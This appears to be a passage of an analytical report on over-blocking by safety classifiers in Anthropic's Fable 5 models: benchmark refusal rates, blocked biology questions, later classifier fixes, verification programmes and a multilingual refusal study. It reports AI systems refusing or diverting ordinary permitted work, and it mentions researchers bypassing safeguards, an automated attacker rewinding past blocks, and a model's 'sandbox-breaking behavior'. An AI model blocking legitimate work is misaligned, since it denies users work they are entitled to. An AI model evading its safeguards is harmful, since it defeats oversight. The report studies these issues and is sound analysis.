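Independent tests of Fable 5 in June 2026, collected in *Claude's Benchmark Problems* in the newsletter The Batch, found a similar pattern. Vals AI, a company that tests models, scored Fable 5 once with Opus 4.8 as a fallback for questions that Fable 5's classifiers blocked, and once with those questions counted as failures. The blocks barely changed the score on Vals AI's overall index, which was 75.14% with the fallback and 74.92% without it. On the graduate science questions of GPQA Diamond, the score fell from 93.18% with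 the fallback to 55.56% without it, and Fable 5 dropped from second place to 94th.

A block lowers the second score only if Opus 4.8 would have got the question right, so Fable 5's classifiers must have stopped at least 37.6% of the GPQA questions. These are exam questions, so it is hard to see what harm the blocks could have prevented. The effect on users depended almost entirely on the fallback. Someone in the Claude app still got a correct answer to nearly every question, while a developer who hadn't turned on fallback got no answer to more than a third of them.

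The rates varied enormously from one test to another.

| Test | Share refused or sent to Opus 4.8 |
|---|---|
| ProgramBench | 100% |
| Vals AI's biology and cybersecurity questions | Nearly 100% |
| Agents' Last Exam (long tasks) | About 35% of tasks |
| Humanity's Last Exam (hard academic questions) | 9% of questions |
| Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index (ten tests combined) | About 8% of tasks |

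The article gives the ProgramBench figure in a chart and doesn't explain it. A long task can involve many requests, and one flag may be enough to count the whole task as a fallback, so the figure may not mean that the classifiers flagged every step. Long tasks are more likely to be flagged for the same reason that long sessions are.

On Agents' Last Exam, the classifiers sometimes misclassified science questions as cybersecurity or biology risks and switched models mid-task. Fable 5 passed 22.8% of the tasks it completed alone. When the safeguards diverted a task to Opus 4.8, the pass rate was 17.6%, close to the 15.8% Opus 4.8 scored on the test by itself. The diverted tasks may have been harder or easier than the others, so the gap of about five points is only a rough measure of how much switching models lowered the pass rate.

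Benchmark rates don't apply to ordinary users, who ask fewer graduate science questions. They are more informative about working scientists, for whom the figure of 5% of sessions was never a realistic forecast.

### Fable 5 from June to November

The day after Fable 5's launch, a writer at Understanding AI asked it "What is protein?" and the system switched to a weaker model. By the time the writer's article appeared, the same question got a normal answer.

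Two days later, Anthropic suspended Fable 5 for everyone. The US government had imposed export controls after learning that researchers at Amazon had bypassed the model's safeguards and used it to identify software vulnerabilities. When Fable 5 returned on 1 July, it had a new cybersecurity classifier, which blocked the Amazon researchers' technique in over 99% of cases. Anthropic said the classifier would also flag harmless requests more often during routine coding and debugging.

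The extra false alarms seem to have brought programmers little protection. Anthropic's own tests showed that several less capable models could find the same vulnerabilities, and that every model it tested could produce the one exploit demonstration Fable 5 had written. An attacker blocked by the new classifier could have used any of those models instead. But the classifier helped end a suspension that had left every user without Fable 5, which may have benefited programmers more than the extra false alarms hurt them.

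In July, the business news site NDTV Profit collected screenshots from users whose biology questions Fable 5 had also flagged. The questions included how a caterpillar turns into a butterfly, what mitochondria do, and what the top ten unanswered questions in cancer research are. Users saw a notice that the safeguards were "intentionally broad right now" and might flag safe, routine work. Annoyed users choose which screenshots to post, so the screenshots can't show how often this happened, but they are consistent with Anthropic's statement that it had launched the model with almost all biology queries blocked.

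Opus 5, released later in July, gave some of these users an alternative. *Claude Debuts Another Opus*, another article from The Batch's publisher, reports that Opus 5's cybersecurity classifier sends requests to Opus 4.8 less often than Fable 5's did, and that biology questions don't trigger a fallback at all. On the Artificial Analysis index, Opus 5 scored 61 at an average cost of $2.03 per task, while Fable 5 with fallback scored 60 at $2.75. A biologist who chose Opus 5 therefore avoided the switching and lost little on general work.

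In August, Anthropic rewrote the rules for Fable 5's biology classifier, with advice from internal and outside experts, and retrained it. Biology fallbacks fell by about 85% in the company's tests. Anthropic expected the largest gains on clinical work and everyday questions, such as what a lab result or a symptom means. The new classifier was still supposed to catch harmful and dual-use research. If it does, about 85% of the earlier biology fallbacks blocked requests that Anthropic was willing to let Fable 5 answer. Some of the remaining 15% were probably unnecessary too, because the company kept a safety margin.

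Fable 5.1 followed in September. Anthropic's *Made with Fable 5.1* reports 60% fewer false positives in cybersecurity and says this is partly because the model may now look for software vulnerabilities, though not write exploits for them. That part of the drop comes from a change in the rules rather than a more accurate classifier. The effect is the same for a security researcher, but the 60% figure can't be read as a measure of accuracy. According to the model's system card, Fable 5.1's safeguards were still more likely to fire than those of Opus 5.

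Fable 5.2 came out in November. Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026) reports that in early testing Anthropic recorded about 55% fewer blocks than with Fable 5.1, with about 60% fewer in cybersecurity and 40% fewer in biology. Anthropic says the safeguards are as robust as before. If Fable 5.1 had kept the August biology classifier and people's questions hadn't changed, biology blocks would be about 9% of their level before August (0.15 × 0.60).

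Anthropic measured all of these reductions itself, and all are relative. Le Goff points out in *Claude Fable 5.2 réduit les faux positifs de 55 %* that users can't tell from the 55% figure how likely their own requests are to be refused. He also mentions an independent test in which Fable 5.2 still handed off a request for a plan to make an application more secure.

Anthropic's page *Claude Mythos 5.2* reports that Fable 5.2 scored 74.6% on a test of scientific research tasks, while Mythos 5.2, the same model with fewer safeguards, scored 75.3%. The page attributes such gaps to the safeguards. But for cybersecurity and protein design, where Fable 5.2's users would lose the most, it lists scores only for Mythos 5.2.

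Professional biologists have gained much less than students and patients. On its help page, Anthropic advises against using Fable 5 or 5.1 for professional biology research or drug development, because the classifiers block a large fraction of queries on virology, toxicology, drug design and molecular design. It also warns of high fallback rates for routine cybersecurity work. Fable 5.2 still blocks most biology research tasks, according to Help Net Security. These blocks are correct under Anthropic's rules, so a more accurate classifier would not remove them.

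### Why Anthropic blocks so much, and what researchers object to

Anthropic begins its case for broad blocking by pointing out that legitimate and harmful requests can look alike. People who make live vaccines have to grow the pathogen they want to protect against. The scientists who developed captopril, a drug for high blood pressure, isolated components of snake venom that make blood pressure crash. A classifier that reads only the text of such a request may be unable to tell who sent it.

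If the classifier can't separate the two, the decision depends on what each mistake costs. Let *p* be the probability that a request is harmful, *H* the harm that a block would prevent, and *L* what an honest user loses from a block. Blocking is worthwhile if

p × H > (1 − p) × L

If *H* is a million times *L*, a developer should block any request with more than about a one-in-a-million chance of being harmful. That rule would block nearly every request in a risky field. Anthropic doesn't publish a calculation like this, but it makes the same kind of argument when it says misuse in biology could be catastrophic.

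A fallback makes *L* smaller, because the honest user still gets an answer. *H* depends on what an attacker could get elsewhere. In the Amazon case, *H* was close to zero because many other models could do the same thing. In biology, Anthropic argues that Fable 5 could offer help that attackers couldn't find anywhere else. As evidence, it describes a test of predicting how genetic changes affect the assembly of a virus's outer shell, a step in designing gene therapies. Models of Fable 5's class beat specialised protein models without specific training for the task. This is good evidence of skill in one part of biology, but making a weapon would take many other steps.

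Critics doubt that *H* is as large as Anthropic believes. Cremieux's *Anthropic, please don't ruin bio for everyone*, a guest post by an anonymous biologist, accuses the company of making strong public claims about biological risk while giving poor evidence that it is competent in biology. The biologist worries more about regulation. If governments required every new model to have the safeguards that Fable 5 had at launch, people couldn't ask about their own health or their undergraduate coursework, and a past interest in biology might be enough to get every query refused. That last fear is more plausible because Anthropic's classifiers also read what the model has stored in memory.

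The August update resolved the complaint about health and coursework, at least for Fable 5. It also slightly weakens the defence of the original classifier. Anthropic needed about two months to remove most of the biology fallbacks, which fits its claim that waiting for a better classifier would have delayed the model by weeks or months. But the early release mainly helped people outside biology, while biologists dealt with the fallbacks and didn't benefit in their own field.

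Joseph Perla, who founded a company that routes requests to AI models, told Axios that his users wanted to rely less on Claude, partly because of these interventions (*Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards*, 2026). His business presumably gains when customers use several models, so he isn't a neutral source. If he is right, broad blocking also sends honest users to competitors whose safeguards may be weaker.

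### When an honest user rephrases

People who are wrongly blocked naturally reword the question, as Anthropic recommends, but attackers do the same. To test Fable 5 before launch, Anthropic had an automated attacker pursue a forbidden task over 400 turns, "restarting and rewinding when blocked". To the company, the record of a toxicologist who has tried six wordings looks much like that of an attacker who has done the same.

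Such records matter because classifiers aren't the only safeguard. Anthropic also looks for patterns of misuse afterwards, and since June it has kept traffic on its most capable models for 30 days by default, partly to find attacks spread over many requests. It says it also uses this data to identify false positives. A string of blocked messages could lead to a better classifier or to suspicion of the user, depending on how somebody interprets it.

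Even if few honest users keep rewording a blocked request, they can outnumber the attackers who do. Suppose a classifier blocks 100,000 people, of whom 100 are attackers. If all the attackers and 2% of the honest users reword their request at least five times, that makes 2,098 people, of whom 1,998, or about 95%, are honest. These numbers are invented, but attackers are presumably rare among blocked users, so a developer that treated persistence as proof of bad intent would mostly punish honest users.

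The toxicologist may also have to pay for her failed attempts, because Anthropic charges for biology refusals. If OpenAI wrongly flags her as high risk, GPT-6 Astra will refuse more of her dual-use requests. Neither company seems to have published how often it suspects honest users.

### Verified access and feedback

If two people can send the same words for opposite reasons, knowing more about the sender helps more than reading the words more closely. Anthropic runs two programmes on this principle. The Cyber Verification Program gives security teams more permissive safeguards on several Claude models, including Opus 5.5 and Mythos 5.2, and the Life Sciences Verification Program does the same for biology work.

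Biologists waited months for their programme to open to applications. At Fable 5's launch in June, Anthropic expected to admit some biomedical researchers within weeks. In August, Anthropic's *Expanding support for scientists* announced the first participants and said that other researchers in biology and chemistry would still be limited to Opus models. The vendor IntuitionLabs described the programme as invite-only in September. By November, Anthropic was telling life scientists that they could apply.

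A user who described applying to the cybersecurity programme on Bubbles compared it to OpenAI's Trusted Access for Cyber, which they had already joined. A researcher who works with models from several companies may therefore have to prove the same thing to each company.

Verification suits people whose employer can vouch for them. Anthropic describes the customers for Mythos 5.2 as vetted organisations, so the biology student with a question about a toxin would probably not qualify, nor would a retired toxicologist or a hobbyist who looks for software bugs. Cybersecurity is a partial exception, because Claude Enterprise customers can use Mythos 5.2 through Anthropic's code-scanning product without joining the programme. Verified users also give up some privacy, since Mythos models retain data for 30 days by default. At Fable 5's launch, the same requirement led the ARC Prize Foundation, which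 runs a well-known reasoning test, to withhold its private questions.

Everyone else can send feedback. Anthropic asks users to report blocks that seem unrelated to its listed subjects or that keep interrupting legitimate work, and says these reports help it narrow the safeguards. This may improve the classifier for later users, but it doesn't get the student an answer today. Reporting also depends on people noticing that the model switched and caring enough to report it. The feedback will therefore tend to over-represent heavy users and people who complain in public, and a classifier tuned on it may improve fastest for those groups.

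### Who gets the errors

Blocking affects users unequally, most clearly by profession. A novelist and a virologist may pay the same for Fable 5, but the virologist can use much less of it. This is partly deliberate, because Anthropic means to stop dual-use research, and partly the result of errors. For example, the activation probe raises extra false alarms on harmless science, which would put scientists at a disadvantage even if the rules permitted their work.

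There is much less evidence about language, and it concerns models' own refusals rather than deployed classifiers. *Low-Resource Safety Failures Are Action Failures, Not Representation Failures* (Aziz, Hanif and Koto, 2026) tested three small open models from the Qwen, Gemma and Llama families on harmful and harmless prompts in 23 languages, sorted by how much text each language has on the web.

| Languages | Harmful prompts refused |
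|---|---|
| Ten with the most text, such as English and Chinese | 87.9% |
| Seven in the middle, such as Arabic and Hindi | 78.9% |
| Six with the least, such as Swahili and Khmer | 43.9% |

The models refused only 9.8% of harmless prompts in the six languages with the least text, which include Swahili and Khmer. Their main error in these languages was therefore answering prompts they should have refused. GPT-4o-mini labeled the responses and agreed with human reviewers 92.5% of the time. It was more likely to mislabel an answer as a refusal than to miss a refusal.

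Aziz and colleagues then looked for the cause in the models' activations. They computed a harmfulness score for each prompt, much as an activation probe does. The scores still separated harmful from harmless prompts in most languages, but in the languages with the least text, harmful prompts scored lower overall. A threshold that works in English can therefore be too high for Swahili and let harmful requests through.

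A deployed probe could have the same weakness, though nobody appears to have published a test of this. Anthropic translated some of its classifiers' training examples into other languages, which may reduce the problem. A probe could also raise more false alarms in a language or dialect whose harmless speech resembles the prohibited examples. Checking this would require false-alarm rates for each language and dialect, but Anthropic has published only overall averages and figures by subject.

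Aziz and colleagues corrected the threshold separately for each language, and one or two labelled examples of each kind were often enough to make the score noticeably more accurate. Pushing a model to refuse more is a worse remedy. One existing method that they adapted for comparison refused so many harmless prompts that it refused harmful ones only 6.8 percentage points more often, compared with 54.5 points for their own method.
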